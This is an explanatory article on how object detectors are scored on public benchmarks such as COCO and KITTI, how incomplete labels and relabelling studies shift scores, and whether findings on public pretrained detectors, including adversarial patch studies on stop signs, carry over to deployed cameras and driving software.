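# Object detectors pretrained on public benchmarks, and whether results on them hold for deployed systems

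## How object detectors are scored, and four meanings of transfer

An object detector finds objects of given classes, such as people, cars or traffic signs, in a digital image. It returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors are used in driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras, drones, and programs that count vehicles or follow the ball in a football match. Most detectors today are neural networks. Two families that recur in the research are YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which finds and classifies objects in a single pass, and Faster R-CNN, which is slower because it first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them.

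Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are public sets of labelled images with a fixed scoring rule. The most widely used is COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. Developers release many detectors for free with weights already trained on COCO, and researchers usually test these models to learn how detectors fail in fog, at night or under deliberate attack. The findings may not hold for a car or camera on the market, which may contain a different model and combines its model with its own lens, tracking and control software.

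### When a detection counts as correct

Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, split detection into two parts: stating that an object of some class is present, and localising it. Checking the class is simple. To check the location, the scoring program compares the predicted box with the labelled one and computes their intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

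IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. In between, IoU falls quite fast. If a labelled box is 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Lin and colleagues describe an IoU of at least 0.5 as the standard requirement for a correct detection, which this prediction meets.

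Each labelled object can be matched to only one detection. The COCO scoring code by Piotr Dollár and Tsung-Yi Lin (2015) goes through the detections of a class from most to least confident and matches each to the best-fitting labelled object that is still unmatched. A detection with no match is a false positive, so a second box on the same car is an error, however well it fits. A labelled object left unmatched at the end is a miss.

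Detectors typically produce many boxes with low scores, most of them wrong, so a working system discards every detection below some confidence threshold. Precision is the share of the remaining detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the labelled objects that the system detects. A higher threshold usually means fewer false alarms and more misses. The engineers who build a system choose the threshold, so two products with identical weights can behave quite differently.

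### Average precision

Average precision (AP) avoids the choice of a threshold by summarising precision over all levels of recall. The procedure, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) sets it out, is to rank the detections of a class by confidence, draw the curve of precision against recall, and take the area under it. Suppose the test images contain four labelled stop signs and the detector returns five detections:

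| Rank by confidence | Detection | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | correct | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 3 | wrong | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 4 | correct | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | wrong | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Recall rises at ranks 1, 2 and 4, each time by 1/4. The precisions at those three ranks are 1, 1 and 3/4, and each of them gets a weight of 1/4:

AP = ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ¾ = 0.6875, or about 0.69

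The detector never found the fourth sign, so the score would have been only 0.75 even without wrong detections. The wrong detection at rank 3 lowers it by another 0.06. The one at rank 5 has no effect, because no correct detection comes after it.

In practice, the benchmarks sample the curve at fixed levels of recall. *A Ranking-based, Balanced Loss Function Unifying Classification and Localisation in Object Detection* (2020) reports that PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark of 20 classes, uses 11 evenly spaced points and COCO uses 101. In the example above, sampling 11 points gives 0.68 and sampling 101 gives 0.69. This small difference comes from the sampling alone, since the detector and images are the same.

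The mean of AP over all classes is the mAP. PASCAL VOC computes it at an overlap threshold of 0.5, while COCO averages it over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*). COCO's rule therefore penalizes loosely drawn boxes much more heavily. The prediction that sat 20 pixels too far to the right, with an IoU of 0.67, is correct at the four thresholds from 0.50 to 0.65 and wrong at the other six. A detector that found every object in the test set, made no false alarms and drew every box that way would have an AP of 1.0 under PASCAL VOC's rule and 0.4 under COCO's. That difference might not matter for a product that only has to register a stop sign ahead.

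*Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) criticizes AP for being insensitive to the confidence scores themselves and offering no guidance on where to set the threshold. If the five detections in the table have scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30, a system with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the first four and finds three of the four signs. If every score is halved, the ranking is the same and AP is still 0.69, but the highest score is now 0.475, so the system reports no signs. A published AP therefore does not show how often a product with a fixed threshold will miss an object, and a change in conditions that lowers all scores together can do more harm in use than one would expect from the benchmark figure.

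### Terms for training and attack

Pretraining is the first, general round of training, which for a detector usually means training on a large benchmark. A pretrained detector comes with the resulting weights, so anyone can download and run it without collecting any training images.

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on images from its intended use, such as pictures from the camera of one make of car. It changes the weights and often the list of classes. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) observes that organisations increasingly rely on pretrained models, either directly or after fine-tuning, and warns that this reliance makes them more vulnerable.

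The most relevant attacks here use an adversarial patch, a printed or digital pattern computed to make a detector err on the object that carries it. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, while an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there.

In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the pattern with full access to the model that the pattern is then tested on. NIST includes knowledge of the training data and the architecture in this access, and says the main reason to study such a strong attacker is to test a system against the worst case. Researchers who compute a patch on a downloaded detector and try it on the same detector have run a white-box attack, even if they lack this access to the product they have in mind.

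A surrogate model is a model that an attacker can access and uses to compute an attack before trying it on a different model. Public pretrained detectors are convenient surrogates because they are free and all their weights are available.

In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker computes the attack on a surrogate model and tries it on a target model whose internals they do not know. NIST uses "black-box" more broadly, to include attackers who send the target many queries and learn from its answers. It also recognises a grey area in which the attacker knows part of the system, such as the architecture but not the weights. This case is realistic for products, because a manufacturer may train a well-known design on private data.

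### Four things called transfer

Engineers who build detectors use "transfer" to mean reusing weights. They fine-tune a model trained on one task to do another, and consider the transfer successful if it gives a better result than training from scratch or uses fewer resources.

People who evaluate detectors also use "transfer" to describe whether an unchanged model keeps its score on images that differ from its training images, a difference known as distribution shift. Lin and colleagues gave an early example with a detector of the kind that neural networks later replaced. Trained on PASCAL VOC, it had an AP of 29.6 on that benchmark's images and 16.9 on COCO's. A copy of the same detector trained on COCO reached only 19.1 on COCO's images, recovering about 2 of the nearly 13 lost points. This suggests that most of the drop came from COCO's images being harder, rather than from their being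 unfamiliar.

In security research, transfer means that an attack computed on one model also works on another.

In the fourth meaning of transfer, a detector's error carries through to the behaviour of the whole product. Component-level success is the share of single images or frames in which an attack fools the detector. System-level success means the product acts wrongly, for instance by driving past a stop line.

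A detector can transfer in one of these senses and fail to transfer in another. "Stop sign" is one of COCO's classes, according to the class list in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet.datasets.coco*, so a downloaded model can detect stop signs without further training. Suppose a patch hides the sign from this model in half the frames, on average, as a car approaches, so that the component-level figure is 50%. Whether the car stops depends on how the misses are grouped, because driving software usually relies on a tracker rather than on single frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a tracker that registers an object after a set number of consecutive detections and drops it after a set number of consecutive misses. One setting tested in the paper, from Baidu's Apollo driving software, uses four detections and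 six misses. With that setting, if the detector alternates between finding the sign in four frames and missing it in four, the tracker registers the sign and never drops it, and the car stops. If the same number of misses comes in one unbroken run before the car has to brake, the tracker loses the sign and the car may drive on.

Wang and colleagues measured a case close to the harmless one: two attacks hid a printed stop sign from YOLOv3 in about 53% of frames, yet the car never crossed the stop line in simulated drives with those detection rates. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on driving software, also attributes the weak effect of stop-sign attacks mainly to tracking, but reports that at 10 miles per hour one attack hid the sign for so many consecutive frames that the tracker deleted its track.

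The other kinds of transfer can also occur without one another. Wang and colleagues printed a sign that other researchers had designed to attack Faster R-CNN and had supplied as an image. Their own copy of Faster R-CNN, taken from a public toolbox, missed the sign in only about 5% of frames, so the attack transferred poorly even though the architecture was the same. They suspect that differently trained weights were the reason. Accuracy on new data doesn't show whether an attack will transfer either, so the attack itself has to be tested. A fine-tuned detector might read the signs of an unfamiliar city well and still be vulnerable to a patch computed on the public model it came from, or it might have lost that weakness during fine-tuning.

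### The inference in four premises

A typical attack study shows that a public detector fails when someone puts a patch on an object, and draws a conclusion about cars, cameras or drones that run something else. To get from "this public model fails" to "that deployed system fails", the argument needs four premises:

- (A) The public detector is a fair stand-in for the deployed one.
- (B) An attack computed on one detector fools another.
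- (C) The attack survives printing, distance, light and the camera.
- (D) The detector's errors make the system act wrongly.

Two of the four meanings, reuse of weights and accuracy on new data, bear on A. B is transfer as security researchers use the word, and D is transfer from a component to a whole system. C matches none of the four meanings, because it can fail even when the detector stays the same. A pattern that worked in a digital image has to work again when it is printed on a surface and seen through a camera. NIST says a physical attack on a detector has to withstand distortions from viewing distance, angle, lighting and the limits of the camera.

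A is a reason to believe B. If a manufacturer fine-tuned a public model, the two detectors have a common origin and may have kept the same weaknesses. Even without a common origin, there is some reason to expect similarity, since NIST cites several papers in which different models learned partly overlapping decision boundaries (the borders between inputs to which a model gives different answers). But A does not guarantee B, as the Faster R-CNN sign shows. B can also be established without A, since a researcher who tries the attack on the second detector and sees it work doesn't need to argue that the two models are alike.

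If any of the four premises is false for a given product, the study does not support its conclusion about that product. The product may still be unsafe, since it may have weaknesses of its own that no test on a public model would reveal, and an attacker who knows about the tracker can design an attack that accounts for it.

Arguments about accidental failure need only A and D. When a detector misses a pedestrian in fog or against a low sun, nobody has computed a pattern that would have to be carried over to a second model or printed. The conclusion that a car will fail where a public detector failed then depends more on the resemblance between the two detectors, because no successful attack on a second model can take its place.

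## What the large detection benchmarks contain

Whether a public detector is a fair stand-in for a deployed one depends partly on the images and labels it was trained on, which are usually COCO's. COCO's selection of photographs, its object categories and the thoroughness of its labeling limit what a downloaded model can detect and affect what its score means.

### How COCO was made

Lin and colleagues wanted everyday scenes in which objects appear in the background, partly hidden, or among clutter. Searching for one kind of object mostly returns tidy pictures with the object large and centered, so they searched Flickr, a photo-sharing site popular with amateur photographers, for pairs such as "dog + car" and for objects together with types of scene. To keep the collection varied, they kept at most five of the pictures any one photographer took within a short period. The final collection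 has 328,000 images.

The candidate classes for COCO came from PASCAL VOC, from frequent words for visible things, and from children aged four to eight, who were asked to name every object they saw indoors and outdoors. The researchers voted on how common, useful and varied the 272 candidates were, removed those for which 5,000 examples were hard to find, and kept 91.

The 2014 release included only 80 of the 91 classes, and those 80 are still in use. Lin and colleagues left out hats, shoes and eyeglasses because there were too many of them, and blenders and hair brushes because there were too few. They also left out plates and desks, which workers confused with bowls and dining tables, and mirrors, windows, doors and street signs, which were too ambiguous and difficult to label.

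Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform labelled the images in three steps. Eight workers marked the classes they saw in each image, and a class counted as present if any of them marked it. Eight workers then put a cross on each object, up to ten per class. Finally, one worker traced the outline of each object, and three to five others judged whether it fitted. Each labelled box is the tightest rectangle around the outline. When an image held more than 10 to 15 objects of one class, such as spectators in a stadium, workers painted over the rest as a single "crowd" region, which the scoring program ignores.

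COCO images contain an average of 3.5 classes and 7.7 labelled objects. Only about 10% of them contain a single class, compared with more than 60% in PASCAL VOC. COCO is therefore a reasonable test of whether a detector works on cluttered scenes.

### The other benchmarks

The version of COCO in common use dates from 2017. Its training and validation sets contain about 123,000 images and nearly 897,000 labelled objects, according to *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2024). Researchers train models on the training set and usually report scores on the 5,000 validation images.

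LVIS uses COCO's photographs but has 1,203 classes. Objects365 has different images and 365 classes, many of them narrower than COCO's. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (Kim, Munsif and colleagues, 2025) reports that Objects365 splits COCO's "car" into car, SUV, sedan and sports car, and "sports ball" into the balls of particular sports. This makes scores on COCO and Objects365 hard to compare class by class.

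Open Images is much larger. Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018), in *The Open Images Dataset V4*, started from every Flickr image with a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which permits commercial use. They did not search for particular objects, and they removed pictures that also appeared elsewhere on the internet. Annotators drew most of the boxes by clicking on the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points of an object. This took 7.4 seconds per box on average, whereas the older method used for the ImageNet challenge took a median of 42 seconds.

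KITTI and Cityscapes consist of street scenes for research on automated driving. BDD100K, nuScenes and Waymo Open are other driving sets, also made up of footage from vehicles. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled KITTI, Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and part of COCO, and their counts of the original labels supply three rows of this table:

| Benchmark | Images with public box labels | Classes | Labelled objects | Kind of image | Figures from |
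|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 11,540 | 20 | 31,561 | Flickr photographs | Penquitt and colleagues |
| COCO 2017 | about 123,000 | 80 | about 897,000 | Flickr photographs | Singh and colleagues |
| LVIS | taken from COCO | 1,203 | 1.2 million | Flickr photographs | Singh and colleagues |
| Open Images V4 | 1.9 million | 600 | 15.4 million | Flickr photographs | Kuznetsova and colleagues |
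| KITTI | 7,481 | 7 | 39,597 | street scenes | Penquitt and colleagues |
| Cityscapes | 3,475 | 8 | 62,649 | street scenes | Penquitt and colleagues |

The benchmarks also differ in what a missing label means. In COCO, an unlabelled object outside a crowd region counts as background. In Open Images, people checked only some of the classes for each image, and the dataset records the others as unknown. LVIS similarly lists the classes that annotators confirmed as present or absent in each image.

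### What a deployer will not find in COCO

The people who took COCO's photographs chose their subjects and often shot from about eye level. A dashboard camera, a surveillance camera on a pole and a drone each record whatever passes, through one lens and from their own height and angle. COCO may well include some similar pictures, but only by chance. The same is true of pictures taken at night or in rain or fog, because Lin and colleagues searched by object and scene and set no quota for light or weather. A good average score on COCO is therefore weak evidence of how a detector performs in the dark.

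COCO has no class for traffic cones, road barriers, vans, trams or wheelchairs. It has "person" and "bicycle" classes but no "cyclist" class, which KITTI does have. A company that needs to detect any of these has to fine-tune a COCO-trained model or train another, so its detector is no longer the one that researchers downloaded and tested.

Other classes are present but rare. Kim and colleagues counted 262,465 people and 43,867 cars in the training images, but only 1,983 stop signs, 1,285 parking meters and 198 hair dryers. The validation images contain 75 stop signs, so detecting one more or one fewer changes a detector's recall for the class by 1.3 percentage points. COCO's mAP gives this class as much weight as "person", which has 11,004 labelled examples in the same images.

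The stop sign is also COCO's only traffic-sign class, because Lin and colleagues dropped the broader class "street sign" along with ten others. A researcher who downloads a COCO model and wants to attack the detection of speed-limit signs would first have to find another model, or collect labelled images and fine-tune one. The seven KITTI classes and eight Cityscapes classes in the table include no traffic signs.

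This probably helps explain why attack studies favour stop signs, though that is an inference from the class lists. Another obvious reason is that a car that ignores a stop sign may cause a crash. Results on stop signs do not automatically extend to other signs. A COCO model can miss a stop sign or mistake it for another kind of object. A product that reads speed limits can also mistake one limit for another, and no experiment on an unmodified COCO model can measure that error.

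### Objects without labels

Even for the classes that COCO does have, many objects carry no label, and a detector that finds one of them gets a false positive for it. In the earlier AP example, there were four labelled stop signs and the third-ranked detection was wrong. Suppose that this detection was really a fifth sign that the annotators had overlooked. Once it has a label, the first four detections are all correct, and each raises recall by 1/5 at a precision of 1:

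AP = ⅕ × 1 + ⅕ × 1 + ⅕ × 1 + ⅕ × 1 = 0.80

AP rises from 0.69 to 0.80. But if the detector also missed the overlooked sign, labelling it lowers AP from 0.69 to 0.55, because recall then rises in three steps of 1/5, at precisions of 1, 1 and 3/4. The detector's output is the same in both cases. Incomplete labels can therefore make a detector look worse or better than it is, depending on whether it finds the objects that the annotators missed.

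Penquitt and colleagues relabelled the four benchmarks to find out how many objects were missing from the annotations. For COCO they covered only the 5,000 validation images, because the roughly 118,000 training images would have exceeded their budget of 5,000 working hours. Three workers in turn marked objects of a given class with points, including doubtful ones, and each added any that earlier workers had missed. Two workers then drew or corrected a box around each point. At least 11 workers chose a class for each box or answered that they could not tell. The votes give a probability for each class, which the researchers call a soft label.

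Finally, experts removed duplicate boxes, and the researchers corrected for the workers' tendency to agree with the class suggested to them. For kitchen objects in COCO, a suggestion raised the probability of the suggested class by 16.8 percentage points on average, and the correction reduced the increase to 7.2 points. The new count includes an object if one class has a probability above 50%.

The last two columns of the next table give missing labels as a share of the original labels. The stricter count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class has a probability of at least 80%.

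| Benchmark | Original objects | After relabelling | Change | Missing labels, all sizes | Missing labels, stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (validation) | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| PASCAL VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 8.4% | 3.6% |

In the wider count, COCO's labels miss 16,219 objects, about 80% of them less than 40 pixels tall. Many are in crowd regions, where Lin and colleagues deliberately stopped labelling individual objects and where the original scoring does not penalise detectors. The number of labelled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039 and the number of labelled books from 1,161 to 3,218, since the workers now labelled every book on a shelf. Missing carrots and books hardly matter for driver assistance, but the number of labelled people also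 rose by 51.5%, traffic lights by 30.5% and cars by 24.4%. Small objects in a street scene are usually distant, so COCO's labels are least complete for the objects that a driver-assistance system would need to notice early.

KITTI's 60% needs similar caution because Penquitt and colleagues labelled objects in regions that KITTI's makers had marked "don't care" and left unlabelled. Outside those regions, their tables list 6,650 missing objects instead of 22,710, or about 17% of KITTI's original label count.

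As a check, three experts searched a sample of 600 COCO images for visible objects without a label. They found that the original labels had missed 13.1% of the objects and the new ones 6.1%. The 13.1% is much lower than the 44.1% in the table might suggest. The experts counted about 7.8 objects per image, while the relabelled set has 10.3, so they may have counted less finely in dense scenes. There doesn't seem to be a single correct number of missing labels, because the count depends on how small an object may be and whether every apple in a crate should be included.

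Singh and colleagues relabelled the same 5,000 images and found 40,689 objects, an increase of only 10.6%. Their version, COCO-ReM, adds objects from LVIS and from detectors trained on LVIS, and leaves some groups as crowd regions. They also found 410 pairs of nearly identical outlines in the original labels, often the same object under two names, such as an armchair labelled both "chair" and "couch".

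The number of stop signs labelled in COCO images can depend heavily on the relabelling method. Penquitt and colleagues labelled 52 in the validation images, where COCO had 75. They attribute such decreases to ambiguous objects and inconsistent rules. Some of the missing signs may be real, though, because when the researchers reviewed all the COCO labels that had no counterpart in their new set, they accepted two thirds as valid. In the training images, Kim and colleagues increased the number of stop signs from 1,983 to 2,684. Their version, MJ-COCO, was produced by a program that combines a detector's predictions on several flipped and rescaled copies of each image, with no manual relabelling, so some of the additional signs may be mistakes.

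### What new labels do to the scores

Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors against the old and the new labels. On COCO, all six lost ground, mostly because they did not find the small objects that now had labels:

| Detector | AP on COCO, original labels | AP on COCO, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 |
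| YOLOv8-World v2 | 44.5 | 43.8 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 |

The models rank in much the same order on both sets of labels. RT-DETR-L and YOLOv8-L swap places, as do Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8-World, but the models in each pair are within three points of each other on both sets. A ten-point lead on COCO therefore probably reflects a better detector, while a one-point lead might disappear if the images were relabelled.

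Three of the detectors had been fine-tuned on KITTI's original labels, and their KITTI scores fell sharply, with RT-DETR-L dropping from 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, which accepts class names as text, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models had adapted to KITTI's way of labelling, while some of the detections counted as Grounding DINO's false positives were real objects. A fine-tuned detector can evidently score well partly by learning which objects the annotators left out. Rare classes may have added to the fall, since mAP weights all classes equally and the labels for "person sitting" in the validation images rose from 40 to 229.

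Singh and colleagues rescored fifty detectors on COCO-REM, and all fifty did better than on the original labels, the best of them by 7.7 points. Scores fell in the COCO table above, but this study scored outlines instead of boxes, and the original outlines were coarse. For four strong models, mean AP rose from 49.6 to 57.3 when the researchers corrected only the outlines, and fell to 55.6 when they added missing objects from LVIS, so additional objects lowered the scores in both studies.

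The sharper outlines also changed the ranking, with models that predict an outline directly, such as Mask2Former, overtaking models that first draw a box and then an outline within it, such as ViTDet. Scores barely moved at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but rose at 0.75 and above, so the new ranking matters little where a rough position is enough.

A third relabelling, Sama-COCO, allows a direct comparison of two sets of human labels. *Benchmarking a Benchmark* (Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues, 2023) describes how up to 500 annotators at a time went through all 123,287 training and validation images, drew tighter outlines and divided crowds into individual objects. The researchers then scored COCO's own validation labels against the new ones, as if the COCO labels were a detector's predictions. The COCO labels reached only 47.0 mAP, and the new labels reached 48.3 when the roles were reversed.

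A detector that reproduced COCO's labels perfectly would score less than half the maximum on Sama-COCO. Part of the shortfall may be an artefact, since labels have no confidence scores to rank them by. Even so, Zimmermann and colleagues point out that some leading detectors score higher than this on COCO. They take this as a sign that networks learn labelling habits specific to their training set. They do not claim that their own labels are better than COCO's.

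An ordinary detector's score drops far less. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on COCO, and it scored 40.3 against COCO's labels and 39.1 against Sama-COCO's. The disagreement between annotators lowered its score only a little because it was already far from perfect on both sets.

COCO's missing labels also affect what a downloaded model has learned, and better validation labels cannot undo that. Training treats an unlabelled person outside a crowd region as background, which may teach the model to ignore people who are small or partly hidden. The effect on overall accuracy appears to be modest. Kim and colleagues trained five detectors on MJ-COCO, a version of COCO with 66% more labelled people. These detectors scored 0.2 to 1.4 points higher than the same detectors trained on COCO when tested against Sama-COCO's labels, and 0.5 to 2.0 points lower when tested against COCO's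 own labels.

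## From public weights to a product: what is shared and what accuracy survives

A company that wants its cameras to recognise people can run a COCO-trained detector as downloaded, fine-tune it on its own pictures, or train its own model on private images. How well premise A holds depends on that choice. If the company runs the detector unchanged, the model in its product has the same weights as the one in a published study. If it fine-tunes the detector, the two models started from the same pretrained weights. If it trains its own model, the two may share only an architecture.

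### Weights used unchanged

Frigate, an open-source program that watches home security cameras for people, cars and animals, runs public weights by default. According to Frigate's *Object Detectors*, the program comes with a ready-made model for Google's Coral accelerator chips and downloads YOLOv6n from a public collection for Hailo's chips. The instructions for Intel hardware start from the public YOLOv9 weights. The settings for the Hailo and Intel models point to a list of COCO's 80 classes. The default list in Frigate's *Available Objects* also contains the 11 classes that Lin and colleagues dropped before COCO's release, including street signs, so a user who sets Frigate to look for street signs will probably never get an alert.

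For these users, premise A is true of the weights. A researcher who tests the public YOLOv9 file may well be testing the same weights a homeowner runs, but the homeowner's detector receives different images. Frigate waits for motion, crops the region around it and enlarges the crop before detection, usually to 320 by 320 pixels. A distant visitor therefore fills more of the detector's input than of the camera's frame, so a miss rate measured on whole frames may be too pessimistic. Because models often confuse trucks with cars, Frigate also renames "truck" to "car" by default, which removes that error from the output.

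Converting the weights for a particular chip can also change the accuracy. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) converted several public detectors to run on an NVIDIA graphics processor and scored them again on COCO. The medium-sized YOLOv8, for which the developers report an AP of 50.2, scored 49.3 with 32-bit numbers and 47.3 with 16-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to compute with. D-FINE, another public detector, dropped from 55.1 to 0.5 in the 16-bit version, then scored 55.0 once the researchers corrected the conversion code. An engineer would surely notice a drop that large, but a loss of about three points, like YOLOv8's, could easily go unnoticed and reach customers.

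Driving software can also contain models trained on public data. Autoware is an open-source driving stack, like Baidu's Apollo, and the Japanese company TIER IV does much of the work on it. The model card for Autoware's *tensorrt bevdet*, a camera-based detector that locates objects in three dimensions, lists nuScenes as the training set. Researchers can therefore study both the weights and the training images.

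### Weights fine-tuned on the deployer's images

Fine-tuning is now easy enough for hobbyists. pyzm's *Model Fine-Tuning* describes a web interface in which users of ZoneMinder, another home-camera program, import their own images, correct a YOLO model's detections and retrain it. For professional customers, NVIDIA offers a traffic-camera detector that they can deploy directly or fine-tune, including to detect classes the original lacks.

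Autoware's developers built its traffic-light classifier in a similar way. Autoware's *Training and Deploying Models* describes how they fine-tuned pretrained networks on TIER IV's internal images of Japanese traffic lights, using 58,600 of the 83,400 images for training and the rest for evaluation and testing. The classifier labels images of lights that another component has already located, so this is only indirect evidence about detectors.

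AWML, a toolkit for training Autoware's models, provides an example from actual vehicles. According to a mirrored copy of its documentation, AWML's *architecture model*, the developers pretrain detectors for lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, mainly on public and machine-labelled datasets. They then fine-tune the model on the project's own driving data to get a base model for a wide range of uses. They list a taxi and a minibus as products. COCO consists of photographs, so it cannot be the source of a lidar detector, but the example shows that a vehicle's developers may well start from public data and finish on their own.

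### Private models on private data

Frigate sells an alternative to its default models through Frigate+, a subscription that costs $50 a year. It advertises the subscription with the claim that models trained on COCO learn to recognise gummy bears as bears. According to Frigate's *FAQ*, the developers spend weeks training a base model from scratch on a sample of images from all subscribers, then fine-tune it on the customer's own images. Most customers still get a public architecture, YOLOv9, but the weights are not derived from a model trained on COCO.

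The classes also differ. The list in Frigate's *Models* includes waste bins, raccoons and delivery company logos, but not stop signs or traffic lights. A study of how COCO models miss stop signs therefore doesn't apply to this product, though a study of how they miss people might. Frigate describes its private models as more accurate but warns that some users will see more false positives at first. It recommends at least 100 checked images per camera, taken in different light and weather.

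Anyone with enough images can realistically train a detector from scratch. He, Girshick and Dollár showed in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018) that detectors starting from random weights could match detectors pretrained on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, if they trained on COCO for long enough. They matched them even with a tenth of COCO's training images. A carmaker with a large store of labelled footage may therefore have little need for public pretrained weights.

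TIER IV trained Autoware's *lidar transfusion* on its internal database. Another Autoware model card mentions about 35,000 lidar frames from that database and states that accuracy can drop on a vehicle with a different sensor arrangement unless the model is fine-tuned. Such cards may omit some of the training history, because AWML's documentation describes public pretraining for the same family of detectors. The card for Autoware's *camera streampetr* lists the training datasets as "not publicly documented". The documentation for *tensorrt yolox*, Autoware's two-dimensional camera detector, includes a small standard YOLOX model and a custom model that adds an output for labeling image regions to the public YOLOX-s design.

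Autoware's users can download its trained weights, even for detectors whose training data are private. Researchers can therefore test Autoware's detectors directly instead of inferring their failures from a model trained on COCO. They can't do this with a car whose maker keeps the weights private. If the maker also keeps its training records private, outsiders cannot tell whether the detector was developed from a public one, so premise A becomes an assumption about that car.

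### COCO rank and rank elsewhere

A company that trains its own model could still use COCO rankings to choose an architecture if the design that does best on COCO also does best on other images.

*Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) tested detectors on pedestrian datasets that they had not been trained on. Detectors designed specifically for pedestrians did well on the benchmarks they were trained on, but a general-purpose detector did much better than they did on unfamiliar datasets. The researchers suspected that the specialised designs were too closely fitted to the popular benchmarks. They also found that varied, crowded images collected from the web were good for pretraining.

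Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) built a much broader test, *Roboflow100-VL*, from 100 small datasets on Roboflow Universe, a platform where users share images they have labelled for their own projects. The researchers sorted the platform's datasets by popularity and removed those with common classes or with only one main object per picture. They then spent 1,693 hours checking and correcting labels. The benchmark has 564 classes and 164,149 images, including aerial photographs, X-rays, scanned documents and pictures from factories.

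Roboflow sells tools for building detectors, and its staff created both this benchmark and the RF-DETR detector with researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. The company has an interest in showing that COCO is a poor guide and that its own detector does well elsewhere. Its published tables are detailed enough for readers to check some of these claims.

Open-vocabulary detectors take class names as text, so they need no fixed list of classes. In a zero-shot test, the detector gets the class names but no training images from the new dataset. Grounding DINO, which does well on COCO, averaged only 15.7 AP in this kind of test on Roboflow100-VL, with 28.2 on plants and animals, 10.3 on industrial images and 2.1 on medical images. It scored 49.2 on ODinW-13, an older collection from the same platform with more ordinary classes.

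This drop is partly because Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately chose datasets that a detector could not solve from class names alone. Some classes are acronyms, such as "DIP" and "MCP", and others depend on context, such as a "block" and a "set" in volleyball. A company that only wants to find people and cars should expect a much smaller loss. Where the classes are rare, a few examples help a lot. Fine-tuning on ten labelled objects per class raised Grounding DINO's average to 33.3, while the best YOLOv8 trained on the same examples reached 23.4. Robicheaux and colleagues attribute the difference to Grounding DINO's larger pretraining, which suggests that the choice of public pretrained model matters most to deployers with few images of their own. This is compatible with the result of He, Girshick and Dollár, because even their reduced setting had thousands of COCO images for training.

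Robicheaux and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of YOLOv8 and three of YOLOv11 separately on all the training images in each of Roboflow100-VL's 100 datasets, and the differences between the models nearly disappeared. The six models' scores range from 37.4 to 51.5 on COCO, but only from 54.9 to 56.5 on Roboflow100-VL. The scores are higher on Roboflow100-VL, probably because its datasets average fewer than six classes each. The researchers suggest that the newer YOLO models may be overfitting to COCO, meaning that their designers have tuned them to its peculiarities.

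The six models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, apart from one tie, but differences this small can depend on the training run and the scoring software. When Robicheaux and colleagues trained two YOLOv8 models ten times each on the small sets of examples, the average over all datasets varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points. Scoring software had a larger effect. YOLO's own program, which computes the area under the precision-recall curve differently, gave the medium YOLOv8 59.8 instead of 56.4, a difference twice as large as the gap between the best and worst of the six models.

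Roboflow designed RF-DETR to adapt better to target datasets. Robinson and colleagues started from DINOv2, a network pretrained on a very large collection of images, and continued training on Objects365. While training on the target dataset, they picked a random configuration at every step, varying the image resolution, the number of layers and other settings. All the configurations share one set of weights, so the researchers could then test thousands of them on validation images and choose a good compromise between speed and accuracy without training each one separately.

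They also scored a wider range of detectors on both benchmarks. The COCO figures for YOLO below are lower than those above because they come from the converted models:

| Detector | AP on COCO | AP on Roboflow100-VL, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 nano | 35.2 | 55.0 |
| D-FINE nano | 42.7 | 58.2 |
| RF-DETR nano | 48.0 | 57.8 |
| YOLOv11 medium | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| RT-DETR | 49.0 | 59.6 |
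| RF-DETR medium | 54.7 | 61.7 |
| D-FINE medium | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Grounding DINO tiny | 58.2 | 62.3 |
| RF-DETR 2x-large | 60.1 | 63.3 |

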